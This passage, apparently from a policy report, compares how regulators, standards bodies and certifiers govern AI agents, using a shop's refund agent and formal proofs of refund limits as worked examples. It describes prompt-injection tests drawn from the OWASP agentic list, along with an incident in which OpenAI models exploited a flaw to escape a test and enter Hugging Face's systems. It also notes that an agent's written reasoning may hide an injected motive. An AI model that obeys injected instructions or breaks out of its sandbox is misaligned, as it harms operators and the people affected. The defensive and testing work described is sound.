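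IMDA also acknowledges more openly that "continuous human oversight over all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale". It advises organisations to measure how often reviewers reject an agent's proposals and how long they take. An organisation that keeps these figures can see when approval has become a formality, since a reviewer who approves everything within seconds may not be reading the requests.

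The Australian Government's addendum on agentic AI, which extends its technical standard for AI, separates what government agencies "must" do from what they "should" do. They must make a person accountable for an agent's decisions, maintain human oversight and explain how the system reaches decisions. The provisions on tools are all in the "should" category. They call for only the necessary access, with clear permissions, execution limits and audit logs. The six cyber agencies treat limits on access as essential too, describing strict adherence to least privilege as critical and accountability and human oversight as prerequisites.

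The Australian Government suggests that one way to meet the requirement to explain decisions is to prompt a model to think step by step and keep the text it produces, but IMDA warns that this text may not accurately reflect why the agent acted. For example, a payment agent's written reasoning could mention the invoice and the contract when the decisive influence was an instruction hidden in an email. Access limits avoid this problem because they work regardless of the model's reasons.

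Little of this is legally binding. The six agencies describe their guidance as general material, not legal advice. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with Singapore's framework is voluntary, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The Australian "must" applies to government agencies, not private companies. The EU's duty of human oversight will be law for high-risk systems, but it won't cover the procurement agent.

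### Finance

Financial supervisors have mostly applied the rules they already had. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025 that explicitly covered agents. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee the risk, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI uses and match the controls to the importance of each use. In the United States, FINRA, which oversees brokers, warned in its annual oversight report for 2026 that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority that a user meant to give them. It suggested that firms consider restricting agents' actions, monitoring their access and tracking their decisions, but the report created no new obligations. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has preferred to rely on existing duties rather than special rules for AI. Some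 of those duties make named senior managers responsible for their part of a firm.

The US banking agencies have left the largest gap. Since 2011, they had expected banks to follow guidance on "model risk" by validating, documenting and monitoring the quantitative models behind decisions such as lending. They revised this guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of its scope because the technology was new and changing quickly. A bank's general duty to operate safely still applies to its agents, but the agencies' main guidance on checking models does not cover how to check an agent that can move money.

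In one of Singapore's case studies, Bank of Singapore, the private-banking arm of OCBC, uses agents to help establish where a client's wealth came from. The agents read tax submissions, company reports and property documents, then draft a memo. Each agent has one narrow task and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. Staff check the analysis and approve the final text. The agents have no authority to accept a client or grant credit, so the worst they can do directly is produce a misleading draft.

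Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, lets its payroll agent go further. As IMDA describes the system, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and a ceiling on the total bank transfer, set at the sum of base salaries plus a margin. This is an authorisation grant, a recorded permission from a system that the agent doesn't control. A protected area of the computer's hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The same area holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference numbers, so an attacker who manipulates the agent can't make it reveal the underlying data.

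The ceiling limits the total, not each payment. Suppose base salaries come to $500,000 and the margin is 5%. The hardware would block a transfer of $600,000, but the ceiling alone would not block $20,000 in false expense claims. To stop those, the company has to rely on its separate expense limits and its validation of each claim. Still, it knows before the run begins that no error or attack on the agent can send out more than $525,000, provided the hardware and the credential work as intended. Bank of Singapore makes its agents safer by requiring human involvement in every decision. Terminal 3 instead limits the possible loss, which takes less of people's time during the run.

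### Utah's prescribing pilot

Health regulators face a harder version of the problem, because a wrong treatment can injure someone and a refund won't repair that. In October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages:

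1. For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews and approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. In the second stage, which runs to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

This is the kind of graduated autonomy that the six cyber agencies recommend, combined with strict limits on what the system can do. The system treats only adults, offers no oral medicines and does not cover severe acne. It prescribes only by selecting from treatment pathways that people approved in advance. These restrictions stay in place as the reviews become less frequent, so by the third stage preventing harm depends mostly on them.

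The early stages provide real but limited evidence. If the physician finds no harmful prescriptions among the first 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. After 500 cases with none, that upper limit falls to about 0.6%. That may well be enough for mild acne and a short list of creams, but not for a drug that can kill at the wrong dose. Nolla Health says that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. A disagreement does not necessarily mean that the system was wrong, but the physician can resolve it before treatment starts in the first stage, whereas nobody may ever notice it in the third.

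The legal arrangement is unusual because it makes a company's own safety plan a condition of its permission. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular product for a limited period, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for Nolla Health's service "solely as outlined in the Proposal", a document that includes the company's safety protocol. If Nolla Health departed from that protocol, it would therefore risk losing the legal cover for its prescriptions. The state expressly does not endorse the product, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under the laws that the agreement leaves in place.

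Utah can't relax federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot started. Even a successful staged review by physicians would not resolve either question.

Critics also object to reducing human review in stages. Utah had already approved a system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board urged the immediate suspension of the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's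 *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, which answered the immediate concern but not the one about later stages. The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that under such plans human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous".

That describes the plan accurately, and its supporters would say this is its purpose. If a physician must always approve every prescription, patients save little waiting time. The complaint is stronger when applied to what triggers each change. As reported, Nolla Health's stages depend on the number of patients, whereas the six cyber agencies would have an organisation extend an agent's autonomy based on evaluation results and withdraw it after failures. If several serious mistakes occur among a hundred patients, the programme should not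 move to the second stage. Utah is still expanding the programme, with three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans or medicines without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*).

### What low-risk-only advice gives up

Utah's pilots illustrate the main objection to the six agencies' advice, which is that an organisation that confines agents to trivial tasks gives up much of their value. If a procurement agent may only draft payments, for example, a person still has to make each one. In medicine, delay also does harm. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nolla Health's service starts at $4.99 a month, and that the company says about one in three Americans live in areas with too little health care. For somebody who would otherwise see no doctor, the agent should be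 compared with no treatment.

The agencies reply that the restriction is a starting point. They say that until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should plan for unexpected behaviour, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the point on 24 July. It encouraged organisations to keep adopting AI, but advised them to begin with clearly defined, lower-risk uses and to extend an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature.

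A test that went wrong at OpenAI prompted that statement. The company had asked a group of models to solve a cybersecurity benchmark, with the usual safeguards deliberately off. To get the solution, the models found and exploited an unknown flaw in software on OpenAI's own systems, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that these were not normal conditions of use. The incident supports the agencies' caution, but it also exposes a weakness in their approach. Limiting an agent's authority works only as long as the barriers enforcing the limits hold, and these models got through one that their developer had built.

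Another difficulty with the reply is that the agencies make greater autonomy depend on evaluation, yet consider current evaluations too unreliable to validate an agent's security. They set no threshold for when evaluations will be reliable enough, so an organisation that took both statements literally could never move beyond its first phase. The agencies also don't define a low-risk task or explain whether an organisation should judge the risk before or after it applies controls. The timing makes a large difference for the procurement agent. Paying invoices is a sensitive task, but an agent that can pay only listed suppliers, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 a day, can't lose more than £20,000 before somebody looks at the accounts.

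Singapore's approach of judging the risk that remains after controls accounts for such cases better. It works best where an organisation can express the worst outcome as a number, as with payments. It works less well for a recruitment agent, because no spending limit or approved list of tools prevents an unfair ranking of candidates. For that kind of agent, the advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks remains more persuasive, as does the EU's decision to regulate by use.

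### What each body asks for

| Control | Six cyber agencies | Singapore (IMDA) | Australian addendum | Utah's acne pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Those whose remaining risk the organisation can tolerate | Left to the agency, within the wider AI standard | Topical treatment of acne that is not severe, in adults |
| Access | Least privilege, with short-lived credentials | Least privilege, within the user's own permissions | Should give only necessary access | Approved treatment pathways only |
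| Tools | Approved list of tools and versions | Trusted servers and tools | Should use approved interfaces | No free choice of treatment |
| Check on each action | Central policy decision for every request | Fixed rules outside the model where possible | Should set permissions and execution limits | Physician's approval, first stage only |
| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions | Must maintain human oversight | Before each of the first 100 patients' prescriptions |
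| Growth of autonomy | In phases, according to evaluation | Gradual, by users, tools and systems | No stages in its rules on governance and tools | Three stages, by number of patients |
| Whom it binds | Nobody | Nobody, though other laws apply | Government agencies, where it says "must" | The company, through its agreement |

Neither these bodies nor the financial supervisors ask for formal assurance, though some of their wording could suggest it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want agents to present "fresh cryptographic proofs" before each privileged call and demonstrate that they are running unmodified code. IMDA calls Terminal 3's payroll credential "mathematically binding". These techniques establish who is making a request, which code is running and what somebody authorised. A payroll agent could pass all these checks and still pay the wrong person, because none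 of them proves that the rules exclude that payment or that the program enforcing the rules has no errors.

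## The case for technical standards and certificates made for agents

The shop and its payment company can both keep careful logs and still be unable to show who authorised a refund. The shop's log might list the agent as "support-bot-2", the payment company's might contain only the shop's account number, and the supervisor who approved the payment might appear in neither. The AI Act will require automatic logs from high-risk systems, and the six cyber agencies want every agent to have its own identity, but neither the Act nor the agencies specify a common format for logs or identities. Supporters of technical standards argue that nobody can check compliance until engineers agree on how agents identify themselves, obtain permission and record their actions. They would leave most of the drafting to industry, because the companies that build agents see the problems first and can revise a specification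 within months.

Auditors have a similar complaint about testing. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), written by staff at the auditing company Eticas, reports that at least 74 lists of AI risks exist and that almost all only name the risks. It identifies the same gap in the AI Act, which offers little guidance on how to measure properties such as accuracy.

The worked example concerns leaks of personal data, which seven legal and technical frameworks cover. It uses published results for GPT-4-0314, an OpenAI model from 2023. Testers put an email address into the model's context and measured how often the model revealed it. The rate was 0% when the model was given no examples of such a disclosure, 51% with one example and 84% with three. Eticas gives its worst severity score to rates of 60% or higher and grades a system on its worst result, so the model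 got an E. Averaging the three rates would have given 45% and hidden how sharply the leak rate rose after a few examples.

Much of that grade depends on choices the law doesn't specify. The 60% threshold is Eticas's own first attempt, and the company publishes its thresholds only for worked examples. An auditor who reserved the worst score for rates above 90% would have graded the same model more leniently, and a customer comparing the two grades would not know why they differed. A shared standard could set a common threshold. But this example involves only text, and there is even less agreement on how to grade an agent's tool calls.

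### NIST's work on agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (NIST, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). NIST worries that without confidence in agents and common ways to connect them, developers "may face a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". It also wants to secure American leadership in AI. Its guidance does not bind private companies, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks often influence what buyers put in contracts and what financial supervisors expect.

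Identity has received the most attention so far. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents. *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) opened a series of NIST posts on the subject on 27 August. Drawing on comments about the February paper, NIST describes many of the weaknesses in agents as "the same issues that have plagued identity management systems for decades". *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October.

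The planned control overlays would be more directly useful to an auditor. NIST's Special Publication 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that many organisations already use, and an overlay adapts it to one kind of system. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the writers of an overlay can select controls, modify them, add guidance and fill in values that the catalogue leaves open.

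Control AC-6, the catalogue's version of least privilege, shows how this could work for the refund agent. An enhancement to it requires regular reviews of privileges but leaves the interval blank. An overlay for single agents might do the following:

- **Select** AC-6 and its review enhancement for every agent that can change records or move money.
- **Modify** the control so that "access" includes each tool and each argument that the model may fill in.
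- **Add guidance** that the limit on a refund belongs in the policy enforcement point, not in the model's instructions.
- **Set the value** for reviews at every 30 days, and after any change to the agent's tools.

An assessor could then ask the shop for its list of tools and the date of its last review, and try to make the agent refund £39 on the £38 kettle. Each of these checks has a clear result, unlike a check for an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity.

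This overlay is imaginary, because NIST has not published one for agents. NIST proposed the project in August 2025, with separate overlays for single agents and for several agents working together. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, last updated on 20 October 2026, lists no draft of either. The only available outline covers predictive AI, such as software that reviews CVs. The October update changed the project's name because an executive order of 29 September told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

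Two other drafts cover evaluation and documentation. The evaluation draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for designing their own assessments. Each assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data about whatever the organisation wants to measure. The shop might stage several hundred conversations, some with forged delivery notes, and use a script to compare each refund with the price paid. Another shop could use the same method to design an easier assessment, so following the framework would not show that one agent is as safe as another.

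The documentation draft, AI 300-1, is stricter about form but leaves out most of what matters in an agent. In *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation*, Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) provide templates for describing datasets and models. They explicitly exclude whole systems because they consider documentation practices at that level less mature. A provider could complete the model template without mentioning that its agent can issue refunds. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when the draft was still an outline, according to CADE Project's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

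| NIST's work | Status | Use in auditing the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authorisation paper | Concept paper; comments closed on 2 April 2026 | Describes a possible demonstration project |
| AI 800-2, automated benchmarks | First draft; comments closed on 31 March 2026 | Advice on running and reporting benchmark tests |
| AI 300-1, documentation | First draft; comments closed on 16 September 2026 | Describes the model, but not its tools |
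| AI 200-2, evaluation | First draft; comments closed on 6 October 2026 | A method for designing a test |
| Guidelines on access tokens | Final, 15 September 2026 | Advice on protecting the agent's permissions from theft |
| Incident practices | Version 1.0, October 2026 | Advice on evidence and response, mainly for developers |
| Control overlays for agents | Planned | None yet |

The incident practices followed a summer in which several developers' models broke out of tests. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices, including checking that monitors work, preserving evidence and notifying the government. The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that compromise its operator's limits and that neither the operator nor an attacker directed. A £900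 refund that the agent issued because of a forged delivery note would not count, since the attacker directed it.

### One refund, from permission to log entry

Two drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) cover records of what agents do. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a way to connect a person's permission with everything an agent then does. It relies on existing standards, including OAuth, which lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another service. The program receives a token, a piece of data that the other service checks before acting.

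Suppose the shop now wants a supervisor to approve each refund. The table shows how the £38 payment moves through such a system, with the log format from *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026).

| Step | What happens | What the system records |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The agent starts work with a short-lived credential, tied to a secret key that it holds | The agent's identity, version and tools |
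| Permission | The supervisor approves a refund of up to £38 on order 4417 | The approval, as an interaction record |
| Token | The shop's authorisation server issues a token for that agent, order and amount, valid for five minutes | Who gave the agent authority, its limits and when it began |
| Check | The policy enforcement point compares the tool call with the token and allows it | An entry that it writes before the payment |
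| Payment | The payment company checks the token and pays the customer | Its own record of the request that it received |
| Result | The payment company confirms the refund | A further entry, linked to the one before the payment |

The records share an identifier, so an auditor can collect them from both companies and put them in order. The payment company records the request as it arrived, regardless of what the agent reported. If a forged delivery note leads the agent to request £900, the enforcement point refuses because the token does not cover that amount. The customer can influence the agent's request but can't write to the server that issues tokens.

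A thief who copied the token could still use it if the payment company accepted it from anyone. Existing standards can tie the token to the agent's secret key, so a copy is useless by itself. Token theft also affects ordinary software, and on 15 September NIST (2026) published final guidelines on preventing it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* that NIST issued them with the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

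Sharif's log format makes later changes detectable. Each entry contains a hash of the entry before it, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. For entry N:

hash stored in entry N = SHA-256(entry N − 1)

If somebody changes the third entry, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the fourth. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate every later hash, so Sharif recommends storing a final hash elsewhere. For agents with stronger identity checks, the draft also recommends that a separate component, such as a gateway, write the log.

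The format protects privacy by storing a hash of the tool's arguments instead of the arguments, so the entry for this refund would not contain the figure £38. An auditor checking that no refund exceeded the price paid would need to get the amounts from another system, and could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered them.

Both drafts are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted as standards. Such drafts lapse after six months unless their authors renew them, and the one by Kuehlewind and Birkholz was due to lapse on 19 November 2026. Sharif's draft includes a table linking the format to laws and standards, but the table is unreliable. The August version still gives August 2026 as the start of the AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems, although the EU had already postponed it. It also describes ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on the life cycle of AI systems, although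 the standard covers logging.

### Testing against the OWASP list

OWASP, a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Testers use the list to decide which attacks and failures to try. For the refund agent, they might write one case for each entry:

| OWASP entry | Possible test on the refund agent |
|---|---|
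| Agent goal hijack | Put an instruction to refund £900 in a delivery note |
| Tool misuse and exploitation | Ask for the same £38 refund ten times |
| Identity and privilege abuse | Ask, as one customer, to see another customer's order |
| Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | Replace the email tool with an altered version |
| Unexpected code execution | Put a computer command in the order notes |
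| Memory and context poisoning | State a false refund policy, then start a new conversation |
| Insecure inter-agent communication | Forge a message from a warehouse agent confirming a return |
| Cascading failures | Return a wrong price and count the refunds that follow |
| Human-agent trust exploitation | Give the supervisor a persuasive but false summary to approve |
| Rogue agents | Run the agent for a week and look for refunds nobody requested |

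Some entries won't apply to every agent. If the shop's agent never communicates with other agents, the tester can simply record that. The list is most useful for preventing omissions, since a tester who thinks mainly about prompt injection may forget about an altered tool or a supervisor who is too trusting.

The OWASP list has no pass mark and doesn't specify how hard a test must be. One tester might try a single forged delivery note, while another tries 200 variations and is far more likely to find one that works. A provider that says it has tested against the list should therefore disclose the test cases, the number of attempts and the results.

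### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for an organisation's AI management system, which is the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to manage its development or use of AI. To certify a company, an outside auditor examines how the company assesses risks and effects on people, chooses controls, monitors results and corrects problems. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

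The auditor might ask the software company that supplies the refund agent to show the risk assessment for the refund tool, the name of the person who approved it and the changes made after the last incident. The company could have assessed the risk of excessive refunds, decided to tolerate losses of £5,000 and documented its reasons. The standard sets no maximum loss, so this decision could conform. The auditor also doesn't have to test how the agent responds to a forged delivery note.

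ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for certifiers. It adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, which already cover impartiality. Certifiers must show that their auditors understand AI as well as auditing, and must allow enough time for the audit. These rules make it harder for certifiers to sell a quick review by someone who knows little about AI, but what they audit is still the organisation.

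Critics are therefore right that the certificate is not evidence that a particular agent behaves well. Still, its supporters can point out that test results go out of date when a provider changes the model or adds a tool, and that a company that has to assess changes and investigate incidents is more likely to notice when those results no longer apply. The certificate supports confidence that the company will maintain the agent, provided it follows its procedures between audits.

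### AIUC-1 and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) designed its standard, AIUC-1, to cover the agent itself. The requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. They combine checks on a provider's policies and technical controls with tests of the agent's behaviour. Outside specialists must test the agent's tool calls at least every three months. The certificate lasts a year. Holders include ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, and UiPath, which sells automation software.

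For the refund agent, such testing could include the forged delivery note that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might never try. Testing every three months also finds new faults sooner than an annual audit. But if the provider replaces the model a week after a test, customers may use the new version for almost three months before it is tested. The result may also not apply to a shop that connects the certified agent to its own refund tool with broader permissions. A buyer therefore needs to know which version, tools and settings the testers used.

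Accountants have begun to adopt the AIUC-1 standard. In October 2026, AIUC and the American accountants' body AICPA launched a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an established type of accountants' report on a service company's controls (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*, 2026). Many business customers already ask their software suppliers for a SOC 2 report, so the combination could spread agent testing faster than a separate certificate would.

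AIUC also connects the standard to insurance against losses that agents cause. In *AIUC $40m*, a commentary on the company's latest fundraising, Neely (2026) argues that the insurance premium comes to serve as the audit, and that an insurer can discipline companies faster than a government framework can because it puts a price on failures and lists what it won't cover.

Suppose an insurer expects a 1% chance each year that the shop's agent will pay out £50,000 in false refunds. The expected loss is £500, and the premium has to be higher than that to cover the insurer's costs. If the shop adds a policy enforcement point that caps the total at £5,000, the expected loss falls to £50 and the insurer can charge a lower premium. This gives the shop a financial reason to install the cap even if no law requires it.

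Insurance works for losses that somebody claims. A job applicant whom an agent unfairly rejects may never find out, and then neither the employer nor its insurer pays anything. The premium for a recruitment agent could therefore be low even if the agent discriminates against many people. This makes insurance a better substitute for regulation in the shop's case than in the employer's. Insurers also have little claims history for agents, so for now their prices partly reflect guesses about how often agents will fail.

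AIUC has a commercial interest in both the AIUC-1 standard and the insurance. Other companies are also building products around the standard. For example, Credo AI's software for managing AI risks now incorporates AIUC-1 and prepares customers for an independent audit.

### Competing drafts and premature standards

NIST set out to prevent fragmentation, but agent developers now face a growing number of partly overlapping documents. On identity alone, these include NIST's posts, the IETF drafts and *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), a guide from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. A provider can follow one of these and still produce records that another company's systems can't interpret.

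The disagreement is smaller than the number of documents suggests. Kuehlewind and Birkholz build their proposal largely from existing work on tokens, credentials and tamper-evident records, and NIST also starts from existing identity standards. The white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* concludes that today's frameworks can handle simple uses of agents, but leaves open how to manage delegated authority and control access for large numbers of highly autonomous agents. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that users and agents expect more fine-grained control than current identity systems provide. A standard today is thus reasonable for an agent that issues refunds within one shop, but much less so for one that hires other companies' agents.

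The evidence that industry can adapt faster than law is mixed. Sharif's first version did not require a log entry before an action, so a company could write all its entries afterwards and present them as evidence that it had checked each action beforehand. After feedback from independent implementers, the second version requires earlier entries for denied and escalated decisions, and for high-risk systems that send messages or move money. A legislature would rarely correct a technical detail that quickly. But NIST had no draft overlay for agents 14 months after proposing the project, while the EU proposed and passed the Omnibus in about eight months. The Omnibus postponed duties, which is easier than specifying them, but the comparison shows that an agreed standard can take much longer than a draft. The EU's harmonised standards are also late.

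NIST's own route to an international standard will also take time. It plans to submit the documentation draft to the US committee that takes part in ISO/IEC's work on AI. If that committee and its international counterpart both accept the project, Amironesei and Dunietz expect NIST to be "just one voice among many". NIST expects such drafts to change during the formal process.

Sharif's correction also shows the danger of standardising too early. If buyers had written the first version into their contracts, providers could have complied with logs written after the event, and buyers would have had to pay or persuade them to change. NIST avoided that risk by leaving whole systems out of its documentation draft, but the draft therefore doesn't help a buyer find out what an agent can do.

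Frequent revision can limit how long a poor requirement lasts, and AIUC says it updates AIUC-1 every quarter. But two agents with the same certificate may then have passed different tests, so a shop choosing between them would have to compare the versions of the standard as well as the certificates.

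## The case for mathematical proof of what an agent can do

Tests of the shop's refund agent cover only the conversations the tester chose, while attackers keep changing their wording until something works. Advocates of formal methods therefore want evidence that doesn't depend on the tester's choice. A proof about the refund system covers every request within its specification and assumptions, including those no tester would think of.

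Such a proof can also remain valid when the provider changes the model. The provider has to repeat its tests, but a proof that refunds can't exceed the price paid, whatever the model requests, still holds. An auditor doesn't have to trust whoever wrote the proof, because a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers writing proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

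### Why the proof concerns the check and not the model

Proofs usually cover the policy enforcement point. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) considers it impractical to formally verify a language model before deployment, because its output varies, developers keep updating it, and its internal reasoning is opaque. The enforcement point is also far smaller than the model. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) describe one for agents and test it on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Their rules for a shop, an airline and a telecom company take up 583 lines.

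The model also has no precise specification. Nobody can prove that it will "handle refund requests sensibly" without first defining "sensibly" for every possible conversation. But the rule "total refunds on an order never exceed what the customer paid" involves only a few numbers, so the shop can prove that a short program follows this rule and then make that program the only route from the model to the payment company.

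The program has to get its facts from somewhere the model can't influence. LeanGuard reads them from the business's database and its record of earlier calls, so a delivery note that mentions a manager's approval doesn't count as approval. It also blocks a call if a fact it needs is missing or malformed. Otherwise, a failed database lookup might look the same as an order with no earlier refunds, and the customer could get the money twice.

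### Two refund rules and a proof

Suppose a customer paid £300 for an order. Under the shop's Rule A, total refunds may not exceed the amount paid. Under Rule B, any single refund above £200 needs an authorisation grant from a person. Let P be the amount paid, T the total refunded so far and x the refund that the model now proposes. Let G be true if a person has granted this particular refund. The rules are then:

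Rule A: T + x ≤ P

Rule B: x ≤ 200, or G is true

The policy enforcement point allows a refund only if x is greater than zero and both rules hold. It adds x to the stored total, T, after allowing a refund and leaves T unchanged after blocking one. x must be greater than zero because a "refund" of −£100 would satisfy both rules and lower the stored total, which would allow another £100 of refunds.

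The model now proposes refunds of £120, £150 and £50:

| Proposed refund | T before | Rule A | Rule B | Decision | T after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120 | £0 | 0 + 120 = 120, within 300 | No grant needed | Allow | £120 |
| £150 | £120 | 120 + 150 = 270, within 300 | No grant needed | Allow | £270 |
| £50 | £270 | 270 + 50 = 320, above 300 | No grant needed | Block | £270 |

If the model had started with a refund of £250, Rule A would have permitted it, but the check would have blocked it until a person approved it. Approval would not permit the final £50, because Rule A has no exceptions.

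The table covers only three requests. To cover every possible sequence, the shop can prove T ≤ P by induction, which means showing that it is true at the start and that no step can make it false.

1. Before the first request, T is 0 and P is 300, so T ≤ P.
2. Suppose that T ≤ P before some request for an amount x. If the check allows the refund, Rule A must hold, so T + x ≤ P, and T + x is the new total. If the check blocks the refund, the total is still T, which was already no more than P.

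The statement is therefore true after any number of requests. The proof does not depend on how the model chose x, so Rule A holds whether the model is accurate, mistaken or under an attacker's control. Even David C's worst-case attacker, who can in effect use the agent's tools directly, can't get more than the price of each order.

Rule B doesn't need induction because it concerns each refund separately, and the check never allows a refund of more than £200 unless G is true. This doesn't show that the shop chose the right rules, since the agent has just paid out £270 in two parts without anybody's approval.

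The proof about Rule A depends on three assumptions:

- Every refund passes through the check. The proof doesn't cover a refund that an employee makes on the payment company's website, or one that the agent makes by running code that contacts the company directly.
- The stored total is correct. If an engineer restores yesterday's backup of the database, T goes back to yesterday's figure and today's refunds no longer count.
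- The check handles simultaneous requests in order. Suppose T is £120 and two requests for £150 arrive together. If the check reads T for both before updating it, each appears to bring the total to £270, and the customer receives £420 in all.

LeanGuard deals with the timing problem by recording an approved call before running it. If the result is unknown, perhaps because the connection failed, the record stays and the system doesn't automatically retry. The shop could likewise add £150 to T before it contacts the payment company. T might then be too high for a while, and the check might block a legitimate refund, but the shop would not pay out too much.

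Rule B also needs G to be accurate. LeanGuard ties each confirmation to one action with particular arguments and lets the agent use it only once, so approval for a £250 refund can't justify a second one. The proof doesn't cover how a conversation becomes a recorded confirmation. In their tests, Sankar and colleagues used a separate language model in place of the confirmation screen, and it sometimes recorded confirmations incorrectly.

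### Runtime enforcement, model checking and theorem proving

Running the three refunds through the check was an example of runtime enforcement, and the induction was a small piece of theorem proving. Model checking is a third method, in which a program explores every state that a simplified description of a system can reach. For the £300 order, with refunds in whole pounds and one request at a time, T can take only 301 values, so a model checker could examine them all. If the description included two simultaneous requests, the model checker would find the sequence of steps that pays out £420.

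| Method | What it does for the refund agent | What the result covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime enforcement | Checks each refund before payment | The requests that actually arrive | The check itself may contain errors |
| Model checking | Explores every reachable state of a simplified description | All sequences of events within that description | The real program may differ from the description |
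| Theorem proving | Derives Rule A from the definition of the check | Any amounts and any number of requests | Somebody has to write the proof, and its assumptions may be false |

Proof and enforcement work best together. A proof doesn't stop a payment unless a program enforces the rule, and an enforcement program with a mistake may let the wrong payment through.

TLA+, a language for describing systems, illustrates what a model checker can look for. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, explains its operators for "always" and "eventually". With these operators, the shop could check that T is always at most P and that every valid refund is eventually paid. The second check matters because a program that blocks every refund would still satisfy Rule A. Wayne, who teaches TLA+, also warns that a correct design does not guarantee correct code.

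Developers already use these methods to find errors in agent software. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's Claude Code had the model Opus 5.5 describe the company's agent-building toolkit in the proof language Lean, and sometimes in TLA+. This led to 16 sets of corrections, including some for race conditions, which are timing errors like the one behind the double refund. Tolmach and Klaus consider this excellent bug-finding, but they don't think it establishes that the toolkit is correct.

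Several systems from autumn 2026 combine proof with enforcement. *Tether* (2026) uses a language model to write a Lean proof, by induction, that a policy's guarantees hold over action sequences of any length. The refund proof has the same form, but Tether's example concerns keeping secret data from the agent. If the model can't find a proof, it can propose a sequence of actions that might break the policy.

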